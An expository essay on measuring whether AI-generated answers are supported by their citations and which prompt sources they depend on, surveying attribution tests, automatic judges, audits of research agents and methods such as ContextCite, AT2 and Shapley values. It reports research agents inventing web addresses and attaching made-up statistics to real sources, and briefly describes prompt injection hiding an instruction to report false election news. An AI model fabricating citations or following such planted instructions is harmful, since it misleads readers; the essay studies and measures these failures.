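Several of these arguments depend on facts that experiments can establish. Researchers can measure how reliable a model's inclinations are on a given subject, which bears on Cappelen and Dever's proposal and on any reliabilist case for knowledge in machines. They can check whether a model affirms a proposition consistently across paraphrases and implications. They can also give a model the same statement twice, attributing it once to a careful source and once to a careless one. If the model's answers shift equally both times, it is responding to the statement but not to the quality of the evidence. Tests of this kind could check Hila's claim that models cannot evaluate evidence, and the claim that their actions are never based on their diagnoses.

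The results would not settle whether reliability is enough for justification, or whether consistent affirmation amounts to belief. Krzanowski and Lipińska think good test scores measure performance rather than cognition, so better scores would not change their minds. It is nearly as hard to say what result would count heavily against Cappelen and Dever, who take the other side. They argue that poor performance does not show the absence of a mind, since children perform poorly at many things, and that finding a representation inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for its having a mental state.

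Two philosophers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model had any evidence for "Ulaanbaatar". But they would have no reason to disagree about how much the traveller should trust the answer, because that depends on how often the model gives such answers when they are right and how often it gives them when they are wrong.

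## Testing whether a source supports a statement

When a model cites a page for "Ulaanbaatar", the traveller can open the page and check whether it supports the answer, instead of relying on the model's track record. Checking a long answer with dozens of citations takes five steps: split the answer into separate claims, pair each claim with its cited source, judge whether the source supports the claim, decide how much support is enough, and combine the verdicts into a score. Language models now do much of this work, and the choices at each step can change the score a great deal.

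### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which much later work builds on. A statement s passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source. In the paper's example, an encyclopedia paragraph says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and that his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. A reader can accept that, according to this paragraph, Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph never mentions his age, so the test allows some reasoning, including arithmetic.

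The test only works on a statement that is clear on its own. Nobody can check the reply "He was 25 years old" against a source without knowing who "he" is. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is incomplete without a date. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators read the statement and any preceding conversation first, and showed them the source only if they understood the statement. An annotator who has already seen the source may use it to fill in gaps in the statement.

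The annotators passed a statement only if the source supported all of it, so even a small change of detail made it fail. Only 16 per cent of the human-written replies in one collection of conversations passed, and 54 per cent of journalists' summaries of news articles did. The writers had presumably added things they knew from elsewhere, so a statement that fails the test can still be true.

### From a sentence to a whole answer

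Worledge and colleagues generalised the test into a definition that covers a whole answer. Let Z be the set of claims that need a source and D the collection of possible sources. An evaluator v gives each pair of a claim z and a source s a score, and α is the lowest score that counts as support. The attribution set is then

A(Z, D, v, α) = {(z, s) : z ∈ Z, s ∈ D, v(z, s) ≥ α}

The set contains every claim-source pair whose score reaches the cutoff. Under AIS, the evaluator is a person who answers yes or no, so the scores are 1 and 0. Many automatic judges give scores in between, so someone has to choose the cutoff.

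The evaluator can check the source for identical wording, a paraphrase or entailment. The statement of Harrison's age passes only the entailment test, because no sentence in the paragraph gives his age. Most automatic tests check for entailment, using either a classifier trained for the task or a general language model.

In practice, these judges have to apply a looser standard than strict logic. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, *The Two Towers* and *The Return of the King* as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes follows only if you already know that these three films make up the trilogy. Most readers would accept the claim as supported, but a strict judge could reasonably reject it.

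### Citation recall and citation precision

Two numbers usually summarise the verdicts. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines citation recall as the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision as the share of citations that support their statements. A system needs both. Citing the entire web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision, while a long report whose only citation is correct would have perfect precision but very low recall.

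Suppose a model writes four sentences about Berlin and cites five documents, A to E:

| Sentence | Cited | What the documents support |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A, B | A supports the sentence; B does not |
| The federal parliament moved there in 1999, and the city has about 3.7 million inhabitants. | C, D | C supports the first half, D the second |
| It has over 2,500 parks and is the greenest capital in Europe. | E | E supports only the number of parks |
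| The Berlin Wall fell in 1989. | none | nothing |

Citations fully support the first two sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50 per cent. The last sentence counts against the answer although it is true, because Liu and colleagues want a source for every statement about the world, however obvious. For precision, they use the formula

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

Here N is the number of citations, T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence, and T_ps is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit. A partly supporting citation earns credit only if the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. A fully supports its sentence, and C and D each earn credit because they fully support theirs together. E earns none because half of its sentence remains unsupported. Precision is (1 + 2)/5, or 60 per cent. The harmonic mean of precision and recall,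 called F1, is about 55 per cent.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the calculation with an entailment model. They count a citation as irrelevant if it doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the other citations still entail the sentence without it. This excludes B, since A is enough, but keeps C and D, because the second sentence isn't supported without both. They also give no credit to a citation if its sentence is not fully supported, which excludes E, so precision is again 60 per cent.

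These scores depend on the choice of unit and cutoff. If the checker splits the answer into six claims instead of four sentences, the documents support four of the six, and recall rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If partial support is enough for a citation to pass, E passes too and precision rises to 80 per cent. *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on writing scientific surveys automatically, counts partly supported claims as supported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, reports full and partial support separately. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 37.4 per cent supported the claim, 46.7 per cent supported part of it, and 15.9 per cent pointed to the wrong paper. Counting partial support would raise the support rate from 37 to 84 per cent.

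### Where the test breaks

Some claims need several documents together. If one page gives Harrison's date of birth and another gives the album's release date, neither alone supports the claim about his age. Splitting the claim doesn't help, because his age is already a single fact. To build an attribution set, a checker scores one source at a time, so it would include neither page unless it treated the two as one source. Gao and colleagues do this by joining all the passages cited for a sentence before judging them. But *ALiiCE* (2024) shows that the joined text can exceed the entailment model's input limit. It also finds fault with the rule for irrelevant citations, which discards a document that supports half of a sentence if another supports all of it, even though a reader might welcome the extra source.

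Vague claims are hard for both people and machines to check. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each output, and any two of them agreed on whether the source supported it about 90 per cent of the time. They agreed less often with two of the researchers, who were stricter, and most of the disagreements came from vague wording in the output or the source. In one case, a system named a charity founded by "john mayer", but its source said only "mayer". A better judge would not settle such cases, so if a claim has two readings and the source supports only one, the checker should record that the claim is unclear.

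When a source supports only part of a statement, a label such as "partly supported" doesn't show how important the unsupported part is. For example, a source might confirm everything a statement says about a drug except the dose, which is the part a patient most needs. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that two or three grades of support are a poor measure of a citation's quality, and it judges each citation in the context of the question, the whole answer and the other retrieved documents.

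The test assumes the source is true, so a model that repeats a false statement from a web page and cites the page gets perfect scores for recall and precision. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of sources to other measures. Worledge and colleagues allow for a second function that scores how suitable each source is, so that a checker can drop untrustworthy ones, but someone still has to supply those scores. The judge also should not use its own knowledge to correct the source, since it would then be testing truth instead of support. The instructions to the judge in *InsightRAG* forbid outside knowledge.

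### Errors by the automatic judge

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) used five automatic judges to check the same answers from systems that summarise scientific literature. The judges rated between about 3 and 18 per cent of the citations as unsupported. The researchers also ran the judges on 208 claim-passage pairs that people had already labelled.

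A verdict is itself evidence about support, so it has a likelihood ratio. For a pass, this is the share of supported claims that the judge passes divided by the share of unsupported claims that it passes. The first two columns below give the results for three of the judges, and the ratios follow from them:

| Judge | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims failed | Ratio for a pass | Ratio for a fail |
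|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for the task | 90% | 54% | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o, a general language model | 46% | 92% | 5.8 | 0.59 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment classifier | 25% | 97% | 8.3 | 0.77 |

A pass from the lenient AttrScore only doubles the odds that the source supports the claim, and a fail from the strict DeBERTa lowers them by less than a quarter. These error rates can't be used to correct the scores on new answers, because they differ from one set of answers to another. If DeBERTa had also failed 75 per cent of the supported claims in the literature summaries, it would have marked at least three quarters of all citations as unsupported, but no judge marked more than about 18 per cent.

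The judges also flagged different citations. When one judge flagged a citation as unsupported, a second judge also flagged it less than a third of the time on average. Any one judge's flags are therefore a poor guide to which citations are unsupported.

Goo and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff so that it guarantees a minimum catch rate. The checker takes n citations that people have labelled as unsupported, has the judge score them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the checker is willing to miss a share m of unsupported citations, the cutoff is the k-th score, where

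k = (n + 1) × (1 − m), rounded up

A checker can set its threshold using the scores of 99 citations already labelled unsupported. To miss at most 10 per cent of new unsupported citations, it flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest of those scores. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 places among the old scores, so the checker has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching it. This guarantee holds only if new unsupported citations resemble the old ones, and it doesn't limit how many good citations the checker flags.

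More capable judges may not solve the problem. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models as judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations. The models' F1 scores for recognising factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, with margins of error too wide to identify a best judge. However, the judges differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations or reject good ones.

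Compared with people, automatic judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), Hwang, Naik and colleagues asked 15 researchers to assess 80 claims. An automatic judge agreed with the researchers 69 per cent of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and it was more lenient than they were in 85 per cent of the disagreements. Excluding one product, whose claims the researchers often found confusing, raised agreement to 75 per cent. In a sample of 102 claims from *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 rejected 12 that a human annotator had accepted. Two people who labelled the same 49 claims in that study agreed on only 88 per cent of them, so no automatic judge could have matched both people on every claim.

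Scores from different judges are not comparable. Comparing systems within one audit is safer if the judge makes similar errors on each system.

### Audits of research agents

A research agent is a system in which a language model runs many searches, reads the results and writes a long report with citations. A citation in such a report can fail because the cited page does not exist, is about something else, or does not support the claim. The last failure is the hardest to notice. Leung and colleagues give the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, cited to a calculus textbook. The textbook is real and covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

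In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited pages exist by trying to open about 23,000 web addresses from ten commercial systems, mostly from 2025. When an address failed, they counted it as out of date if the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, had a saved copy, and as invented if it did not. Depending on the system, between 5 and 18 per cent of addresses failed to open, and between 3 and 13 per cent were apparently invented. A real page that nobody archived would also count as invented, so the figures for invention could be too high for obscure pages, though Rao and colleagues consider them conservative.

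Research agents invented 10.7 per cent of their web addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for models with ordinary web search. But the comparison included only two agents, and their combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent rather than research agents in general. Google's agent supplied most of the agents' addresses and had a rate of 13.3 per cent, while OpenAI's had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than most of the ordinary search models.

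Invented web addresses are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of confirmed dead links fell from between 5 and 16 per cent to below 1 per cent for each model. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, often because a site blocked automatic visits. Most of those the researchers checked in a real browser were accessible or merely blocked.

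A cited page can load and be relevant without supporting the statement it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. A program extracted the citations and tried the links, and a language model judged whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the main comparison, at least 94 per cent of links worked and at least 80 per cent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 per cent supported the facts. A reader who just opens a few links to see whether they look right would miss most of the failures.

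Onweller and colleagues also varied how much searching two of the models could do. The share of citations that supported the facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but their method could also have contributed. The program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. The judge then checks each source separately, so it marks a claim that combines two sources as unsupported by either. If longer searches led the models to write longer passages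 or combine more sources, the scores would fall even if the models processed each page just as accurately. An audit that judged cited sources together could separate these explanations.

### Which step introduces the error

Many research agents divide the work among several components, each run by a language model. Searchers find pages and condense them, researchers write notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A citation can go wrong at any stage. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems (AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions.

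They compared each component's output with the input it had received, assuming that the input was correct. For each sentence in the output, a judge first looked for supporting passages in the input. If the passages did not fully support the sentence, the component had invented something. Otherwise, the judge checked whether the passages had citations and whether the component had kept the necessary ones. This added three kinds of error: relying on uncited input, giving no citation, and giving too few. For each faulty sentence in the final report, the researchers worked backwards from the orchestrator until they found the component that had introduced the error.

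| System | Citation recall of the report | Errors traced to the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

The result for AI-Q is surprising because its orchestrator made mistakes in 31 per cent of sampled sentences and its researchers in 71 per cent. One reason is that some of what the researchers write doesn't reach the final report. Another may be that the tracing procedure starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the citation for it, the procedure records only the orchestrator's error.

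Low recall also reflected different kinds of error in different systems. About 95 per cent of the errors in TrajectoryKit's reports were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. In MS-Agent's reports, only about 11 per cent were inventions. Most of the others were missing or faulty citations, some of which pointed to the system's internal notes instead of a web page. MS-Agent's claims usually had some basis in the material its components had received, but the reader had no way to check them.

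Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they instructed the orchestrator not to use uncited information. In the other, they replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. Each change raised recall from 64.5 to about 70 per cent, but the standard errors were three to four points, so the gains could partly be chance. The automatic judge adds uncertainty too, since its labels matched those of human annotators for 76 per cent of 50 sentences.

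### What a passed test establishes

If a claim passes the test and the judge was right, the reader has evidence for the claim that is as good as the source. The test does not show where the model got the claim. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT answered questions without any retrieved documents, and a search program then attached the best-matching Wikipedia passage to each sentence. About 27 per cent of the sentences passed the support test. The passages attached to these sentences gave readers a reason to accept them, but none of the passages was in the prompt when the model wrote its answer. The model may have learned the same facts from Wikipedia during training, or from another source. Citation faithfulness therefore requires both that the cited document supports the statement and that it helped to produce it.

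## Testing which parts of the prompt an answer depends on

The simplest way to check whether a document helped produce an answer is to delete it from the prompt and run the model again. Researchers use the term "source" for each piece they might delete, whether it is a whole document, a sentence or a single token.

### Leave-one-out scores

If the model wrote a new answer after each deletion, the wording might differ just by chance, because systems often pick tokens at random. The usual method therefore keeps the original answer fixed and computes how probable that exact text is with and without the source. With C, Q and R again standing for the documents, the question and the response, and sᵢ for one source in C:

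leave-one-out score of sᵢ = log P(R | C, Q) − log P(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Suppose deleting a document lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.20. The score is ln(0.95 / 0.20), or about 1.56, which means the answer was 4.75 times as probable with the document as without it. A score of zero means the deletion did not change the answer's probability. A negative score means the document made the answer less likely, which can happen when the document contradicts it.

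Leave-one-out scoring takes one extra model run for each source, so a long prompt can require thousands of runs. Because it removes only one source at a time, it can also hide the effect of sources that repeat each other.

### Random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to score many sources with fewer runs. It deletes each source with probability one half, computes the probability of the original answer, and repeats this with new random selections. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

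logit P(R) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i is still in the prompt and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the source's score. The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The logit can take any value, whereas a formula of this kind for p could predict impossible probabilities such as 1.3.

In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 runs to score 98 sentences. With so few runs, many sets of weights would fit the results equally well. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a fitting method that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly zero. This works if an answer depends on only a few sources, which was usually true in the data Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined. In the Antarctica example, two sentences appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer. Deleting both changed the logit by about the sum of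 their separate effects, so the formula fitted well.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sources and measuring how far the log-probability of the answer fell. They also checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including leave-one-out scores and the similarity between each source and the answer. Because both tests rely on deletions, they show that the scores predict what the model would do with a shorter prompt, but they don't show how it processed the full one.

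### Learning from attention

Even 32 extra runs for every answer take a lot of compute. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method called AT2 that reduces this compute by using attention weights. A model contains many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head's weights determine how much it takes from each earlier token. The model computes these weights anyway, so collecting them takes almost no extra compute.

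Simply averaging the attention weights over all heads is unreliable. In the ContextCite experiments, it worked nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but quite badly for Phi-3-mini. One reason is that heads have different functions. When Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head attended strongly to those three numbers, while others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

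AT2 learns how far to rely on each head. The score of a source is a weighted sum:

score of sᵢ = θ₁a₁ᵢ + θ₂a₂ᵢ + … + θₕaₕᵢ

Here aₖᵢ is the attention from head k to source i while the model writes the answer, and θₖ is that head's coefficient. AT2 fits the coefficients so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions on 2,000 training examples, with 32 deletions each. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less total compute than a method that needs 32 runs per answer.

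AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate formula to many deletions for each answer, and coefficients learned from a general dataset worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. But for a new answer, AT2 only predicts the effect of deleting a source. If a prompt is very unlike the training examples, it would be safer to delete the top-scoring sources and measure the effect.

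Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to attribute answers to the model's own written reasoning. When a model reasons before answering, a document's score can depend on whether we keep that reasoning fixed. Suppose a model reads a document, writes "the coating turns blue" in its reasoning, and then answers "blue". If we delete the document but keep the reasoning, the answer will probably stay just as likely, because the model can still copy "blue" from its reasoning. The document then gets a score near zero even though it supplied the colour. To measure the document's whole effect, we would have to delete it and have the model write its reasoning again.

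### When either of two documents is enough

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.20 when it has no documents, and with probability 0.95 when it has document A, document B or both. Deleting A leaves B, so the probability stays at 0.95 and A's leave-one-out score is 0. B's score is 0 for the same reason, and both scores would still be 0 if they were calculated from log probabilities. But deleting both documents lowers the probability by 0.75, so the answer does depend on them.

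This is overdetermination, and the Shapley value handles it better. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among the players in a game. Here the players are the sources. We add them to the prompt one at a time, record how much each raises the probability of the answer, and average each source's contribution over every possible order. Whichever of A and B is added first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.95, and the other then adds nothing. Each source's Shapley value is therefore (0.75 + 0) / 2 = 0.375, and the two values sum to the full increase of 0.75.

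For n sources, with v(S) for the probability of the answer when the prompt contains only the set of sources S, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out source i. The last bracket is what i adds to S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The Shapley value has a blind spot of its own. The table compares four ways in which an answer could depend on two documents:

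| | No document | A only | B only | Both | Leave-one-out (A, B) | Shapley (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either is enough** | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0, 0 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| **Both are necessary** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.375, 0.375 |
| **Only A matters** | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0 |
| **Memory is enough** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

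Two documents get the same Shapley values whether either one is enough to produce the answer or both are needed. The difference matters when judging how well supported the answer is, because the answer would survive the loss of one document only in the first case. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the two cases, so it is worth computing them as well as Shapley values.

ContextCite also deletes sources in combination, so it can detect this kind of redundancy. Fitting its formula to plain probabilities for all four combinations in the first row, without the LASSO penalty, also gives each document a weight of 0.375. But if ten documents were each enough to support the answer on their own, ContextCite would usually miss the dependence. A random selection deletes all ten about once in a thousand runs, so the chance of this happening in 32 runs is about 3 per cent. Otherwise, the probability doesn't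 change and every score is zero. Deleting all ten as a group would reveal the dependence in one run, if the tester knew which documents to group.

Methods of this kind don't help in the last row, where parametric memory alone gives 0.95. The probability is the same for every combination of documents, so any score calculated from these probabilities is zero, whether the model ignored both documents or copied the answer from one. AT2 learns to predict the effects of deletion, so it is not an independent check either. The model's memory is the other redundant source, and removing it would require retraining the model without the examples from which it learned the fact.

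Real cases are rarely this exact, so the choice of scale matters. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 from memory and a document raises it to 0.999, the log-probability rises by only 0.05, but the logit rises by about 4.0, nearly as much as the 4.3 for a rise from 0.20 to 0.95. A document that mainly confirms what the model could already state may therefore look irrelevant when measured in log-probability but important when measured in logits.

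### Calculating Shapley values

With 98 sentences, the Shapley formula involves 2⁹⁸ possible prompts, so nobody can compute it directly. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, use the standard shortcut of sampling random orders and averaging over those. If they sample M orders of n sources and the value of a set always lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate is within

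√(2 ln(2n/δ) / M)

of its true value. For 10 sources, 50 orders and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to about 0.49, which guarantees very little. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would take nearly 4,800 orders. Actual errors are often smaller than such a bound, but anyone who computes Shapley values by rerunning a large model will notice the cost.

Chen and colleagues avoid rerunning the language model by training a small network to predict how useful a set of sentences is for answering a question. They illustrate the problem of redundancy with a question about the current dose of a painkiller and who authorised it. Two sentences in the prompt give the new dose of 8 mg, and two name the medical officer responsible. Leave-one-out scores for these four sentences ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, about the same as for a sentence about hallway lighting. The four sentences' Shapley values ranged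 from 0.5 to 0.8.

This example was constructed to make leave-one-out scoring fail. On standard benchmarks, the two methods ranked useful sentences above useless ones almost equally well. On one dataset, Shapley values ranked 78.4 per cent of pairs correctly and leave-one-out scores 77.9 per cent, and the results on another were nearly identical. Redundancy may be uncommon in those benchmarks. Leave-one-out scoring has more difficulty when a search step returns five copies of the same press release.

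*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley values to single tokens, because a sentence in an answer may contain several facts from different places. It also replaces the language model with a predictor that needs less computation. For each token in the documents, the method stores a numerical representation of the text just before it. To attribute a word in the answer, it finds the document tokens whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that word, and takes a vote among those tokens to predict the word. A set of document tokens has a value of 1 if the vote yields the answer's word and 0 otherwise. Because this predictor is simple, an algorithm can compute its Shapley values exactly in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of tokens.

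On a dataset where people had marked which passage each key word came from, TokenShapley chose the right passage 92.5 per cent of the time for answers attributed with Llama-3, compared with 83.9 per cent for a method based only on similarity. But people mark passages by reading them, so this result mostly concerns whether a passage supports the answer, rather than whether the model used it. Xiao and colleagues measured use by deleting the chosen sentences from news articles and recording how much the log-probability of a summary fell. It fell more when ContextCite chose the sentences, using 64 runs (1.38), than when TokenShapley chose them (1.01).

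A Shapley value describes only the function used to calculate it. Both papers calculate Shapley values using a stand-in for the language model, so their scores are evidence about the model only to the extent that the stand-in behaves like it.

### Counting only what is unique

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, think that repeated sources should get less credit. If a prompt contains the same safety instruction five times, an explanation that credits all five copies could suggest that five separate things influenced the model. Their method, RISE, scores each part of the prompt by its conditional mutual information with the output:

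RISE score of Cᵢ = I(Cᵢ ; T | rest) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ ; T | rest)

Here T is the model's next-token distribution, and I(Cᵢ ; T | rest) is the reduction in uncertainty about T from learning Cᵢ when the rest of the prompt is already known. This is a statistical quantity, so estimating it requires data from many prompts or generation steps.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that two exact duplicates both score zero under RISE, because each adds nothing once the other is known. This conflicts with what they say a good explanation would do. In their example, one person tells a woman looking for a café to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says something different. She turns left. They say that a good explanation would credit the first person and give the second almost nothing, but the formula doesn't favour whoever spoke first. For documents A and B, RISE would therefore agree with leave-one-out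 scoring. Its zeros would mean that neither document is unique, but could easily be misread as showing that neither was used.

The experiments give only weak support for RISE. In one test with redundant prompts, Sengupta and colleagues measured how much each method's scores split across duplicates. Attention did best with 0.29, ahead of RISE with 0.50 and leave-one-out scoring with 0.73. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper gives RISE between 0.06 and 0.10, which is hard to reconcile with 0.50. In a second test, on GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out scoring had identical figures. RISE's rankings were also the least stable when the prompt changed in ways that didn't affect the answer. Sengupta and colleagues regard this instability as intended, since RISE moves credit away from copies, but it would be difficult to tell apart from noise.

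Scoring each part of a prompt by deleting it can give most of the credit to the question. In one example, leave-one-out scoring gave the question 92 per cent, because almost any answer becomes improbable without it. This is true but doesn't help someone who wants to know which document mattered. RISE gave the question approximately zero, which also seems wrong, since a different question would have had a different answer. A simpler remedy is to keep the question in place and score only the documents, as ContextCite does.

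### Fewer runs for long prompts

Leave-one-out scores are easy to interpret, but they require running the model once for every source. Researchers have sped up the calculation by reusing stored computations, scoring groups of sources first, or substituting a smaller model. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with guaranteed accuracy in which the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt.

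Their method gives each source a dial that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). Let φ(w) be the log-probability of the fixed answer when the dials are at w = (w₁, …, wₙ). The effect of turning dial i all the way to 1 can be written as a Taylor series, which starts from the full prompt and adds corrections:

φ(eᵢ) = φ(0) + (slope for i) + (second-order term for i) + (third-order term for i) + …

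Here eᵢ means that dial i is at 1 and the others are at 0. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, gives the slopes for all n dials at once, using a small multiple of the compute for one run. If each dial's effect were linear, these slopes would be enough. The later terms are harder to compute because there are n² second-order coefficients, n³ third-order ones, and so on.

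To estimate these terms, the method turns all the dials at once by random amounts and records how every slope changes. The change in the slope for source i depends on all n dials. The method multiplies this change by the random amount for dial i and averages the result over many random settings. Because the amounts are independent, the influence of the other dials cancels, leaving the second-order term for i. The method estimates higher-order terms similarly. Each random setting provides information about all n sources, so the same settings can be used for every source.

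The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the overall size of the coefficients of order r, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires that

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ

for every positive B and every order r, where α(B) is a bound that does not grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, for example, each order has a limit four times smaller than the one before, so a few orders are enough. The limit also covers all the sources together. A longer prompt can spread the same total curvature over more sources, but it can't have more of it. Only a limited number of sources can therefore be hard to estimate, and the algorithm identifies these and deletes them one by one to get exact scores.

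For an error proportional to ε, with a fixed chance of failure, the number of runs is of the order of

min{ n, √(log(1/ε)) / ε }

The second expression doesn't contain n, whereas an adaptation of an earlier technique by Sam Gunn, who introduced stability for studying training data, would need a number of runs that grows with log(n)/ε². However, each run in the new method takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes the higher-order terms. The constants in the proof are also large. For ε = 0.01 and 99 per cent confidence, they give more than 100,000 runs, so the guarantee doesn't reduce the number of runs for a prompt with fewer sources than that. In practice, far fewer runs may be enough.

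Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no method of the same kind can use fewer runs, up to a constant factor. Their proof uses functions of the form φ(w) = wᵀAw, where A is a symmetric matrix of random numbers. The leave-one-out values are then the diagonal entries of A. Each query reveals only what A does to a couple of chosen vectors, so after too few queries many diagonal entries remain largely unknown, and the best guess for at least one will probably be too far off. The bound applies to methods that treat the model as a black box returning values and derivatives, so a method that used the model's internal structure might do better.

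They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with a prompt of 12 short news items. The seventh item described a ceramic coating that turns blue when heated, and the question was about its colour. Deleting this item caused by far the largest fall in the log-probability of the answer. The estimated coefficient sizes fell over the four orders they examined, as stability predicts. The new estimates also varied less than those from the adapted older technique.

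However, they had first scored the seventh item exactly, because its slope was the largest, and then kept it in the prompt while they studied the other 11. The test of stability therefore covered only items that were irrelevant to the question. We don't yet know whether stability holds for prompts in which many sources interact strongly, such as a puzzle that needs every clue. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that with 12 items it may be faster just to delete each one. The method also has the same limits as the scores it estimates, so for documents A and B it would correctly estimate that both scores are zero.

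### What a high score means

A source with a high score made the answer more probable, but it isn't necessarily a reason to accept the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document, such as an instruction to report false news about an election. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. They also combined the two kinds of test by giving a model only the highest-scoring sources for its answer and asking whether the answer followed from them. This separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than giving the model the whole context and asking the same question.

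Deletion can also lower the probability of an answer for reasons that have little to do with the deleted content. If a sentence introduces Marta Jensen and the next begins "She", deleting the first leaves a pronoun with nobody to refer to. The model may then do badly because the prompt is now odd. Different deletion methods can also give different scores. ContextCite removes the tokens, so everything after them moves to an earlier position. AT2 and the sketching method block attention to the tokens instead, and the sketching method explicitly keeps the remaining text in its original positions. A third option is to insert a placeholder such as "[removed]", but this indicates to the model that something is missing.

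A passage's score also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Liaw and colleagues told the model to answer using only the provided text. Suppose a prompt with that instruction asks for the capital of Germany and contains one encyclopedia entry about Berlin. If we delete the entry, a model that follows the instruction should reply that the text doesn't give the capital, so the entry gets a high score. Without the instruction, the same entry might score close to zero, because the model could easily name Berlin from memory.

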